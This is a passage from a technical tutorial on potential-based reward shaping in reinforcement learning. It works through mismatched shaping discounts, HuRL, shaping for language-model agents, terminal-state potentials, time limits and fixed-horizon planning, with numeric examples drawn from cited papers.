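
A policy that is optimal in the shaped task falls short of the best policy in the original task by at most this same number, because the residual reward cannot offset a larger shortfall.

The stay-or-exit example reaches the limit. To treat it as a continuing task, one can replace the terminal state with a state of potential 0 that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward. The potential then has a range of 10, so the limit is 0.1 × 10/0.1 = 10. Setting γ_s = 1 changed an advantage of 5 for exiting into an advantage of 5 for staying, a change of 10.

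At γ_s = 1 the limit equals the range of Φ, however close γ is to 1. Raising the task discount γ from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the residual reward from 0.1 × Φ to 0.001 × Φ per step, but the weights of all the steps then add up to 1,000 instead of 10, so the product is the same. The agent in A therefore refuses exits worth less than 10 whether γ is 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999.

When γ_s is smaller than γ, the limit can be many times the range. With γ = 0.999 and γ_s = 0.99, the limit is nine times the range, and the agent in A would give up as much as 90 in reward to leave. With the two values swapped, the limit is only 0.9 times the range. A designer who forgets to update the shaping reward is therefore worse off after raising the task discount than after lowering it by the same amount.

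Whether a distortion of this size matters depends on the task's rewards. If the only reward comes at the goal, a potential that approximates V∗ has a range about as large as that reward, so a distortion as large as the range could cancel the reward. If the task gives a reward on every step, returns grow as γ approaches 1, while the distortion at γ_s = 1 stays the same.

A running robot is an example of the second kind. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with γ = 0.99 but deliberately set γ_s to 1, and they acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. Their potentials score the robot's orientation, height and joint positions, and by their formulas add up to between 0 and 6, so the mismatch can change the gap between two policies by at most 6. A robot that perfectly followed the commanded speed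 and turning rate for ever would earn 15 per step, or a discounted total of 1,500. A gap of 6 is 0.4 per cent of that total, so the residual reward could only reorder policies that were nearly equal. If the only other reward had been a single 5 at the end of a run, the same potentials could have changed which policy scored higher.

### Any uneven potential can mislead

The previous section showed that a mismatched shaping reward can be written in the matched form with some other potential only if Φ is constant. If Φ is not constant, we can use the residual reward to construct a task in which the shaping changes the optimal policy.

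Take any two states x and y with Φ(x) > Φ(y), and suppose that γ_s is larger than γ. Let the agent begin in a third state, move to either x or y, and then stay there for ever. The residual reward favours x by

D = (γ_s − γ)(Φ(x) − Φ(y))/(1 − γ)

As with the direct route and the detour, a task that pays D/2 for the other option, the move to y, is enough to make the shaped agent choose wrongly. (If γ_s is smaller than γ, the task pays for the move to x instead.)

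If the designer knows that the agent can't move and stay so freely, the curl test of Jenner and colleagues may still expose the mismatch. For two routes that pass through m₁ and m₂, the discounted shaping totals differ by

(γ_s − γ)(Φ(m₁) − Φ(m₂))

On a grid, an agent can step to any neighbouring square and back, so the test fails wherever two neighbours of the same square have different potentials. If the agent can also stand still, a square counts as its own neighbour, and only a constant potential passes.

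An exception can occur when the agent has to move on every step. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, with one potential for all the black squares and another for all the white squares, every path alternates between the colours. All paths from a given square then collect the same residual reward, so the mismatch is harmless. But this potential gives the agent no guidance, since every move from a given square earns the same shaping reward. The exception also disappears if bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

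### When a mismatch does no harm

A constant potential c, in a continuing task, adds (γ_s − 1)c to every reward. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) contains a proof that such additions are harmless: adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c and leaves all advantages unchanged. (In a task with episodes, a constant reward per step can matter, because the agent may be able to change how long an episode lasts.)

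For the same reason, adding a constant to an uneven potential doesn't make the mismatch better or worse in a continuing task. Only the differences between potentials matter, so the bound contains the range of Φ, not its largest value. Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method.

Other harmless cases depend on the task. If the best policy's return exceeds that of every suboptimal policy by more than the bound, it stays the best. A mismatch also does no harm if the agent's choices don't affect the potentials it meets later, or if the best policy also collects the most residual reward, as when the agent in A exits for 5 at γ_s = 0.8.

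### A task with no reward of its own

One way to isolate the effect of a mismatch is to set the task reward to zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0, so all policies are optimal. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) shows that in this case matched shaping gives every policy the value −Φ(s), so all policies remain optimal.

When the discounts differ, only the residual reward distinguishes one policy from another. If γ_s is larger than γ, the best policy has the highest discounted total of potentials, and if γ_s is smaller, it has the lowest. When the potential rises towards a goal, an agent with the larger γ_s would go to the highest-potential state it could stay in and remain there, and one with the smaller γ_s would get as far from the goal as it could.

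In state A with R = 0, staying is worth −10 with matched shaping, 0 with γ_s = 1, and −20 with γ_s = 0.8. Exiting is worth −10 in all three cases.

A designer can use this as a test before training by setting the task reward to zero, leaving the shaping reward in place, and computing the action values on a small version of the task. If the shaping is correct, every action in a state s should have the value −Φ(s), so a difference between actions indicates an error. Unlike the exit worth 5, this test detects errors in both directions. The small version needs to give the agent a choice between states with different potentials, because otherwise a mismatch may not make the action values differ.

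### When the shaping discount is the one that matters

The analysis so far measures damage against the task discount, the one the agent optimises. Cheng and colleagues instead want a policy that performs well under the discount in the shaping reward. They deliberately train with a smaller discount because problems with a short horizon take less experience to solve. The residual reward is then useful because it can stand in for the part of the future that the smaller discount cuts off.

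If Φ is the optimal value function V∗ at the discount γ_s, the replacement is exact. The agent's Bellman equation contains the residual reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and

(γ_s − γ)V∗(s′) + γV∗(s′) = γ_sV∗(s′)

The right-hand side is what an agent with discount γ_s would use, so the two agents have the same optimal policies.

The earlier choice between a reward of 8 now and 10 three steps later shows this in numbers. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 8, because waiting is worth only 7.29 to it. Suppose the designer wants the choice that is right at 0.99, and sets γ_s = 0.99 and Φ = V∗ for that discount. The three states on the way to the later reward then have potentials 9.80, 9.90 and 10. Arriving in them earns residual rewards of 0.09 times those numbers, or 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. At the agent's own discount of 0.9 these are worth 0.88 + 0.80 + 0.73 = 2.41. Together with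 the 7.29, waiting is now worth 9.70, as it would be at a discount of 0.99, and the agent waits. (The matched part of the shaping reward subtracts the same amount from both options.)

With a potential that is only approximately right, the guarantee weakens quickly. Cheng and colleagues prove that if Φ is within ε of V∗ everywhere, after adding whatever constant gives the best fit, an agent that solves its own problem perfectly loses at most

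ε × [(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_s)]²

at the discount the designer cares about. For γ = 0.9 and γ_s = 0.99 this is 100ε, so an error of 0.1 in the potential could cost up to 10 as far as the bound goes. The bound covers the worst case, and a rough potential can do much better.

They illustrate this with a row of ten states in which the best policy at a discount of 0.9 always moves right. An agent trained at half that discount without any potential was too short-sighted to find this policy. It found the policy when the potential was the value function of an agent that moves at random, but not when the potential was the value function of the short-sighted policy. Random moves earn even less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy. But their value function rises and falls along the row as V∗ does, so the residual reward drew the agent in the right direction.

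## Where the two discounts come apart in practice

Cheng and colleagues deliberately let the two discounts differ. Designers also do this by accident, because the shaping reward and the learning algorithm are often in separate parts of a program, each with its own setting for γ.

### Progress bonuses without a discount

The obvious way to reward progress is to add the rise in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), to the agent's reward, which is shaping with γ_s = 1.

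Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a bonus of this kind to train a language model that operates websites. A larger model first splits each task into subgoals. For example, to find certain issues in a software project, the agent has to open the project, go to its issues, open the label menu and choose the right label. A second network estimates the agent's progress P, between 0 and 1. The agent receives a bonus of 0.3 × [P(s′) − P(s)] on each step and a reward of 1 for completing the task. The potential is 0.3P, and because the learner's discount is 0.9, the residual reward is 0.03 × P(s′).

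That looks tiny next to a reward of 1, but at this discount a distant success is worth little too. Suppose the agent has reached P = 0.75 on a path that can't succeed, and starting over would take 25 steps. Success on the last of them is worth 0.9²⁴, or 0.08. Going back costs 0.225 in progress at once, and the progress that the agent regains, spread evenly over the other 24 steps, is worth only 0.10. The total is −0.04, while staying put earns 0, so the shaped agent should stay put. Without shaping it should start over, since a late success still beats none. (The settings are Wang and colleagues', but the situation is invented.)

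### A new γ and an old shaping reward

People tune γ like any other setting. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tried PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 on six simulated robot tasks. The best discount for each task was below 1.

If the shaping discount were fixed at γ_s = 0.99 throughout that sweep, the residual rewards in the five settings would be, in order, 0.04Φ(s′), 0.02Φ(s′), zero, −0.005Φ(s′) and −0.01Φ(s′). Each agent would be learning a different task, and the sweep could select the discount with the most helpful residual instead of the best discount.

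Some programs also raise γ during training, so that the agent solves a short-sighted problem first. The bound from the residual formula shows how much a fixed shaping discount can then distort the gap between two policies, in multiples of the potential's range:

| Learner's γ | Shaping code fixed at 0.9 | Shaping code fixed at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 0.5 |
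| 0.99 | 9 | 0 |

A designer who can't update the shaping reward during training should compute it with the final discount. The mismatch between the two discounts then shrinks to zero over training, whereas with the initial discount it would start at zero and steadily grow.

Many algorithms learn from stored transitions, and if the stored rewards already include the shaping term, they still reflect the old γ after the code is corrected. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by storing the raw task reward with each transition and recomputing the shaping term whenever the discount changes.

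### Actions that take several steps

A robot's action may be "go to the next room", which takes a different number of time steps on each occasion. If the agent's objective discounts by time, and an action begins in s and ends k steps later in s′, the potential of s′ enters k steps later too. On the next decision the agent leaves s′, and the objective multiplies that −Φ(s′) by γ^k relative to the start of the action. The two cancel only if the shaping reward is

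F = γ^k Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Code that uses γ for every action leaves a residual of (γ − γ^k)Φ(s′), which grows with the length of the action.

Suppose γ = 0.9, state A has potential 0 and state B has potential 10. A slow action leads from A to B in four steps, and a quick one leads back in one. The correct shaping reward for the slow action is 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, which the −10 for leaving B cancels once it is discounted over four steps. The one-step formula gives the slow action 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead, so each loop adds 2.44. Over endless five-step loops, the discounted total is 5.96, so the shaping rewards the agent for going back and forth between A and B, much as the bicycle agent was rewarded for riding in circles.

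None of this applies if the learner discounts once per decision, however long the decision takes. Then γ is correct for every action. But a different error can creep in when a program repeats each action for several frames, computes the shaping reward on every frame and adds up the results without discounting them. For four frames the sum is

γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + Φ(s₃)]

and the last part is a penalty for passing through promising states. Computing the shaping reward once per decision, from the first and last state, removes it.

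### Average reward

The designer of a machine that runs indefinitely may care about the average reward per step and not discount at all. The plain progress bonus is then correct, because it adds up to Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) over N steps, and if the potential is bounded, this total divided by N approaches zero as N grows.

A designer who carries over γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from a discounted learner changes the objective. In the long run, the states that the agent enters are the same as those it leaves, so both have the same mean potential Φ̄. The shaping reward therefore averages

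γΦ̄ − Φ̄ = −(1 − γ)Φ̄

per step. Suppose a delivery robot can follow a circuit that earns 1 per step and has a mean potential of 10, or another that earns 0.95 and has a mean potential of 0. With γ_s = 0.99 the first circuit's average falls to 0.90, and the robot should switch to the worse one. The penalty falls on exactly those states that the designer marked as promising.

### When the actor and the critic discount differently

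Many learning algorithms, PPO among them, have two parts. The actor is the policy that the program trains, and the critic is its estimate V of that policy's value function. After each transition, the critic provides an estimate of the action's advantage,

δ = r + γ_c V(s′) − V(s)

and the actor raises the probability of actions with a positive δ. Here γ_c is the critic's discount.

For a discounted objective, the theory also requires multiplying the actor's update for step t by γ^t, because what happens at step t has only that weight in the return from the start. At γ = 0.99, the update for step 300 should have a weight of about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report that practitioners usually omit this factor but still use discounting in the critic.

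The agent's objective is then unclear. Zhang and colleagues recount Philip Thomas's earlier argument that the truncated update follows the average reward if the policy does not affect which states the agent visits. Chris Nota and Thomas later proved that without this unrealistic assumption, the update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. They also gave an example in which it leads to a policy that is poor by both the discounted and undiscounted standards.

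If there is no objective, there is no discount of the objective for γ_s to match, and the theorem about optimal policies has nothing to apply to. Matched shaping survives all the same, as long as γ_s equals the critic's discount. An exact critic for the shaped rewards has the values V − Φ, so the advantage estimate becomes

r + γ_cΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ_c[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γ_cV(s′) − V(s)

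For example, let γ_c = 0.9 and r = 0, and let the two states have values 5 and 6 and potentials 2 and 5. Without shaping, δ is 5.4 − 5 = 0.4. With shaping, the reward is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and the critic's values are 3 and 1, so δ is 2.5 + 0.9 − 3 = 0.4. Shaping leaves δ unchanged for every transition, so the actor's update is also unchanged, whether or not the program multiplies it by γ^t. Many PPO programs sum δ over several steps with shrinking weights, and shaping doesn't change that sum either.

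So shaping doesn't correct the error caused by the missing factor or make it worse. If the unshaped agent would end up with a poor policy, the shaped agent will too. This argument assumes an exact critic, but a real critic takes time to learn the −Φ shift in values.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments give practitioners a reason not to restore γ^t. They trained two simulated robots at six discounts each, and PPO without the factor did better than PPO with it in 8 of the 12 cases, even when they measured the discounted return. They attribute this mainly to what the network learns from late transitions, which the factor gives almost no weight. When they reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, so that late transitions were misleading, PPO without the factor did much worse than PPO with it in 10 of 12 cases.

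Choosing γ_s is harder if the designer wants a high undiscounted return and sets γ_c = 0.99 only to make learning easier. Shaping with γ_s = 0.99 leaves the agent's optimal policy unchanged. Shaping with γ_s = 1 matches the designer's undiscounted objective but not the critic's discount, so it leaves a residual of 0.01 × Φ(s′) in the critic's rewards. If Φ resembles the undiscounted value function, the residual may help, as it did in the choice between 8 now and 10 later.

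### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

In Cheng and colleagues' method, HuRL, the smaller discount is λγ, where γ is the original discount and λ lies between 0 and 1. The residual reward is

(γ − λγ)Φ(s′) = (1 − λ)γΦ(s′)

HuRL gives the learner a discount of λγ and adds only the mismatch term, (1 − λ)γΦ(s′), to the task reward, leaving out the matched part of the shaping. Cheng and colleagues call the potential a heuristic and write h for Φ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the learner's discount is 0.9405 and the added reward is 0.0495 × Φ(s′). At λ = 0, the learner looks only one step ahead and relies on the potential for everything after that. At λ = 1, it solves the original task without the potential. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the mismatch is temporary.

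They split the return that the learned policy loses, compared with the best policy, into regret and bias. Regret is the part due to solving the shorter problem imperfectly. It counts mistakes in all the states that the agent visits, so an algorithm that learned to act well only at the start would not do. Bias is what comes from solving the shorter problem in place of the real one. Writing Ṽ∗ for the optimal value function of the shorter problem, it equals

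[V∗(s₀) − Ṽ∗(s₀)] + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × E[Φ(s′) − Ṽ∗(s′)]

where E averages over the transitions that the agent makes. Lowering λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but can increase the bias. In the second part, a potential that is too high for the states the agent visits adds to the loss, with a weight of 4.95 in the example above.

Improvability is a more useful criterion for choosing Φ than the worst-case bound on its error. Cheng and colleagues call a potential improvable if every state has an action for which r + γE[Φ(s′)] ≥ Φ(s), so looking one step ahead with the best action never lowers the estimate. They prove that such a potential never exceeds Ṽ∗, so the second part of the bias can't be positive. The value function of any policy, even a bad one, is improvable.

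In the stay-or-exit task, suppose the original discount is 0.95, the learner's discount is 0.9 and the exit reward is 5. A potential of 10 in state A is not improvable, because staying gives 9.5 and exiting gives 5, both less than 10. With this potential, the learner gains nothing by exiting. A potential of 5 is improvable, because exiting gives 5. The learner would then exit for any reward above 2.5, so it exits here.

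Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on simulated robots, with soft actor-critic (SAC) as the base algorithm and 30 runs per setting. One task had a sparse reward, with an arm receiving −1 on every step until it reached a target. They built the potential for this task mainly from the distance to the target. Plain SAC and SAC with matched shaping both struggled, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. On four tasks with frequent rewards, they fitted the potential to the returns of earlier policies. HuRL again learned faster, although the gain on one robot was minor and HuRL may have settled on a worse solution on another.

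Matched shaping did worse than no shaping at all. Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons: it shifts the values to a scale that SAC handles badly, and it doesn't let the learner shorten its horizon. Their comparison can't separate these reasons, because no agent combined the full shaping reward, including the matched part, with the smaller discount. A shorter horizon alone wasn't enough, since HuRL with a potential of zero gave no improvement over SAC with the same head start. Cheng and colleagues also varied λ on one robot, and performance dropped once it went above 0.98, which supports the idea that the mismatch itself produced HuRL's gains. HuRL did have a tuning advantage, because they tuned SAC first and then tuned the schedule for λ.

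### Language models as agents

Some popular methods for training language models have no critic. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's return with the group's average. Matched shaping with a terminal potential of 0 adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every return, so subtracting the average removes it. A refinement called GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took after the same observation. If the potential depends only on the observation, the shift is again the same for all of these actions and cancels. In such methods, this shaping has no effect, so potentials can guide the model only if they are used in another way.

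*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential to score actions in household tasks in a text world and in online shopping. All failed attempts have a return of 0, so if the model has to put a mug in a cabinet but opens the cabinet and then wanders off, opening it gets no more credit than wandering off. *PGPO* therefore gives each observation a potential Φ, the average discounted return of all attempts that passed through it, and scores an action by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The returns have a separate discount, η, and γ is 1 by default.

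Zheng and colleagues describe the score as a training signal and do not claim policy invariance for it. This is consistent with their objective, where the score enters as an advantage and not as a reward, so no later step cancels it. The separate γ also has almost no effect, because they standardise the scores of all actions taken after the same observation. Subtracting the mean removes −Φ(s), and dividing by the standard deviation removes γ, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. After standardisation, an action that completes the task immediately scores no higher than one that guarantees the next action will complete it, although with η = 0.95, for example, the second is worth 5 per cent less. The GiGPO advantage, which they keep alongside the score, does reflect the delay.

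In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use potentials only to interpret their rewards. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs, each a series of steps called tactics. Every tactic in a valid proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, a tactic receives −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from the error onwards. Assuming γ = 1, they write the rewards of any single attempt as potential differences, working backwards from a potential of 0 at the end.

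Any list of rewards can be written as differences in potential. For a valid proof of three tactics, the empty proof at the start must have potential −3, but for an attempt that fails at its third tactic, it must have potential 0.2. No function of the state can give both values, so the theorem doesn't apply, and Kim and Yun state that they claim no guarantee of optimality. Their training also doesn't sum the tactic rewards over a proof, so there is no sum in which the potentials could cancel and no discount for the shaping to match. When they did train on summed rewards, the model proved 57.5 per cent of one benchmark's theorems within 64 tries, compared with 59.2 per cent for their method.

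The web agent with the progress bonus has a real discount of 0.9, and Wang and colleagues' claims about it are less consistent. They say they follow a pragmatic approach to shaping rather than the classical one, and in their appendix they prove invariance only for the matched formula, which they don't use. Yet they also write that the progress network "does not bias the optimal policy away from true task completion", reasoning that the critic learns only from task success.

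That separation makes the problem worse. In the example with values 5 and 6, a critic that ignores the shaping rewards gives δ = 2.5 + 5.4 − 5 = 2.9 instead of 0.4, so the whole bonus remains in the advantage. Part of Wang and colleagues' training signal has this form, and setting γ_s to 0.9 would not correct it. The bonus did improve the success rate on validation tasks, which was only 31 to 32 per cent when the bonus's weight was between 0 and 0.1, and they chose a weight of 0.3 because it worked best. But this improvement doesn't show that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

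In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the language model writes the reward function, and small PPO policies with γ = 0.99 learn from it. On one grid task, where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent after the model had revised its code in response to training results. The paper does not claim policy invariance, and its example of a typical bonus is 0.2 for picking up a key. If the potential were 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, matched shaping would give 0.198 for picking it up, −0.002 on each further step, and −0.2 when the task ends. The plain bonus omits both deductions. If the task ends within about 70 steps of the agent's finding the key, the final deduction is larger than all the per-step deductions combined, after discounting.

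## Terminal states and time limits

In the key-and-door example, matched shaping subtracts 0.2 when the task ends, but only because the final state has potential 0. If that state has a nonzero potential, the agent can keep part of the shaping reward. The optimal policy may then change even though γ_s equals γ.

### What remains after N steps

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, applies the telescoping sum to an episode that stops after N steps. The agent never leaves s_N, so nothing cancels the potential it gained by arriving there, and

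return under R′ = return under R + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every policy's return. It also adds a boundary term, γ^N Φ(s_N), which can differ between policies because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends and after how many steps. This term vanishes in an endless run with γ below 1, but in practice every run is finite. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that a finite-horizon learner that maximises the shaped return is therefore not maximising the original return.

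### Two exits

Grześ's example has a state with potential 0 and two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The episode ends at either exit, so the agent should take the second.

With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for taking the first exit and 100 + 10γ for taking the second. The first is better if 990γ > 100, which means γ > 10/99, or about 0.101. Discount factors used in practice are far above that. At γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for taking the first exit, which is the wrong one, and 109 for taking the second.

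Discounting doesn't help if the exits are further away. Suppose both are 50 steps from the start and nothing else gives a reward. Discounting then shrinks the reward of 100 and the shaping reward on that step by the same factor, so the threshold is still 10/99.

The error remains because the program stops at the exit. If it kept running and the agent stayed in the first exit forever, then at γ = 0.9 the agent would get a shaping reward of 900 − 1,000 = −100 on each further step. Those penalties would have a discounted total of −900, which would exactly cancel what the agent gained by entering.

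### Why the potential itself has to be zero

Grześ fixes this by setting Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode stops. The boundary term is then zero for every policy, and the two exits again yield 0 and 100. The same state can have its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed a slightly different approach, setting the last shaping reward to zero. This removes the potential of the final state, but it also means that the potential of the state before it is no longer subtracted. The sum then ends with γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}), so the same problem occurs one step earlier.

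Suppose there is one extra state in front of each exit, with potential 1,000 on the first route and 10 on the second. An agent on the first route receives 1,000γ when it enters the extra state, and no later shaping reward cancels it. An agent on the second route receives 10γ, plus the task's 100 one step later, for a total of 110γ. The wrong route therefore has the higher total at every discount factor above 0. With a terminal potential of zero, the last step has a shaping reward of −1,000 on the first route and −10 on the second. These cancel the earlier shaping rewards, so the totals are 0 and 100γ.

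Ng and colleagues treated goal states separately, but their condition concerned the shaping reward for actions that start in a goal. Grześ contrasts this with the goal's potential, which affects the reward for the step into the goal. At γ = 1, a goal with potential 1,000 would satisfy the older condition, since staying there earns a shaping reward of 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. However, the potential would still have added 1,000 to the agent's reward on arrival.

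Values other than zero are sometimes safe too. Bahrpeyma gives the more general requirement that the boundary term must not depend on the agent's actions, and setting the potential to zero at absorbing terminal states is a standard way to ensure this. Without discounting, any constant works. Grześ shows this by writing the task as a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The boundary term is then the average potential of the goals, weighted by the policy's probability of ending in each. If every goal has potential C and every policy eventually reaches a goal, that average is C for every policy.

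With discounting, giving every terminal state the same potential C can change the optimal policy, because the term γ^N C depends on the episode's length N. If C = 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that terminates after one step gets 9 from this term, while one that terminates after five steps gets about 5.9. The term therefore favors shorter episodes when C is positive and longer ones when C is negative.

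### Termination and truncation

A walking robot's task may end when the robot falls, which is called termination. If the robot is still walking after 1,000 steps and the program resets it, the program has cut the episode short even though the task has not ended. This is called truncation.

Published advice about truncation conflicts. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) require a potential of zero at a time limit, as Grześ does. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in lava, but keep the ordinary potential at their grid worlds' 324-step limit. Either choice can be correct, depending on what the learning algorithm does at a timeout.

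*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) describes two ways to handle a timeout. After each transition from s to s′, the learner moves its value estimate for s towards a target. If it treats a timeout as an end with value zero, the target on the last step is the reward r. If it bootstraps, the target is r + γV(s′), because V(s′) estimates the rewards the agent would have collected had the episode continued.

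Shaping should lower either target by Φ(s) and do nothing else. If the learner treats the timeout as an end, the shaped target is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the unwanted γΦ(s′) disappears only if the designer sets Φ(s′) to zero. A learner that bootstraps uses a critic trained on shaped rewards, whose correct values are V − Φ. The ordinary Φ(s′) then has to stay in the shaping reward, where it cancels the −Φ(s′) in the critic's value and leaves the correct target, r + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

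Suppose that γ = 0.9 and r = 0, the last step goes from potential 4 to potential 5, and V(s′) without shaping is 6. The four combinations give these targets:

| What the learner does at the timeout | Ordinary potential, Φ(s′) = 5 | Potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as an end with value zero | 0.5, too high by 4.5 | −4, correct |
| Bootstraps from the shaped critic | 1.4, correct | −3.1, too low by 4.5 |

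The first mistake leaves an error of γΦ(s′) in the target, and the second leaves −γΦ(s′). Discounted to the start of the episode, these errors are ±γ^N Φ(s_N), which is the boundary term again. If potentials are positive, the first mistake rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out, and the second penalises it for this.

A method that sums the rewards of complete episodes, without a critic, does not bootstrap, so it needs a potential of zero at timeouts as well as at true terminal states.

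The potential at a timeout is easy to get wrong because separate parts of the program compute the shaping reward and handle the timeout. Pardo and colleagues found that popular benchmarks presented time limits to the learner as ordinary terminations. Shaping code that relied on the same signal would set the potential to zero at every timeout. If someone later corrected the learner to bootstrap at timeouts, the shaping reward would become wrong even though its code had not changed.

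The resulting error may also vary during training. If the agent can't see how much time remains, the same state is only sometimes the last of an episode, so only some of its updates contain the leftover term. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different states and with different frequency, so the average error changes too.

### Is the time limit part of the task?

Shaping can be made consistent with either treatment of a timeout, but the two treatments define different tasks. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and an episode lasts at most three steps. They trained three agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, at a discount of 0.99:

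- An agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stood still.
- An agent that bootstrapped at timeouts always headed for the 50, which is right if the three-step limit exists only during training.
- An agent that did neither always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to arrive.

The last agent's mistake is unrelated to shaping, and correct shaping would not fix it. Each shaped target would equal the unshaped target minus Φ(s), so the agent would still confuse the two kinds of ending.

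The difference is easier to see in a one-legged hopping robot. When Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit, because falling then no longer reduced its reward. Another agent, which bootstrapped at timeouts, trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

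When the time limit is part of the task, a potential that looks sensible can change the best policy if it isn't zero at the end. In another of their examples, an agent can stay in state A for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. Suppose γ = 1 and a designer gives B a potential of −2 to discourage the agent from entering it. If B keeps that potential when time runs out, jumping on the last step earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent never jumps. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the time limit, the jump earns 1 again. Jumping one step earlier still earns 0 in total, because the task rewards are 1 and then −1, and the shaping rewards are −2 and then +2.

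### How quickly the boundary term fades

If a designer leaves the ordinary potential in place at a time limit and the learner doesn't bootstrap, the size of the error depends on γ^N:

| Task discount γ | Limit of 50 steps | Limit of 200 steps | Limit of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | less than 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
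| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar use γ = 0.99 and a time limit of N = 324 steps, so γ^N is about 0.04. They calculate that the time limit can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ^N times the largest potential, which is small compared with the reward of about 1 for reaching the goal. With the same limit and γ = 0.999, γ^N would be about 0.72, and the bound would provide little evidence that the effect is small.

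At γ = 1, the boundary term doesn't shrink as episodes get longer, so a designer who trains without discounting can't rely on a long time limit to make the error negligible.

The table also overstates the protection from a smaller γ, because it compares the boundary term with a reward at the start. This comparison is reasonable for a robot that receives a reward on every step, since most of its discounted return comes early. But in a task that gives a reward only at the goal, discounting shrinks that reward too. An agent that can either reach the goal on step 190 or be in a high-potential state at step 200 is choosing between two small amounts.

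### Planning to a fixed horizon

For some planning algorithms, the boundary term is the whole purpose of shaping. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, studied agents that plan while they act and can look only a few steps ahead. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a belief, b, which is a probability for each possible state. Before each action, the planner compares the plans for the next H steps. With shaping, a plan's score is

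rewards over H steps + γ^H Φ(b_H) − Φ(b₀)

Every plan starts from the same belief, so only the potential at the horizon can affect which plan is chosen. This potential acts as an estimate of the reward beyond the horizon, much as a chess program scores the positions at the end of its search. If it were set to zero, shaping would have no effect on the choice.

Eck and colleagues tested potential-based shaping in RockSample, in which an agent explores a grid with rocks of unknown quality. The agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. A planner with a short horizon tended to leave early because the reward for leaving was certain and close. With any of three potentials, the planner earned more of the original reward at the shortest horizons and never earned significantly less at any horizon. The most successful potential encouraged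 the agent to find out about the rocks before leaving.

They also wrote that maximising the shaped reward maximises the original one, because the shaping reward uses the planner's γ. This can't be exactly true at a fixed short horizon, because shaping could not have improved the results if it had left the planner's choices unchanged. Grześ reports that Eck and colleagues later proved invariance only as the horizon approaches infinity. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) likewise credits them with formally stressing that the original theorem concerns tasks that never end or that have a fixed absorbing state.

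(The two positions are compatible. For an agent whose task really ends after H steps, the leftover potential is an error. For a planner that will continue after step H, a potential of zero would be the error, since it would ignore everything that comes later.)

Grześ applies the same reasoning to R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and assigns an imaginary high value to every state it hasn't explored enough. Its planned paths stop at the first such state, so the boundary term contains that state's potential. The potentials of explored states cancel, and only those of unexplored states can influence where the agent goes next. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had required the potential to be at least V∗ everywhere, to keep the algorithm optimistic about unexplored states. Grześ traces this requirement to a mistaken extra term in their formula. He proves that unexplored states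 only need potentials of zero or more, provided that known terminal states have a potential of zero.

### The same reward on every step

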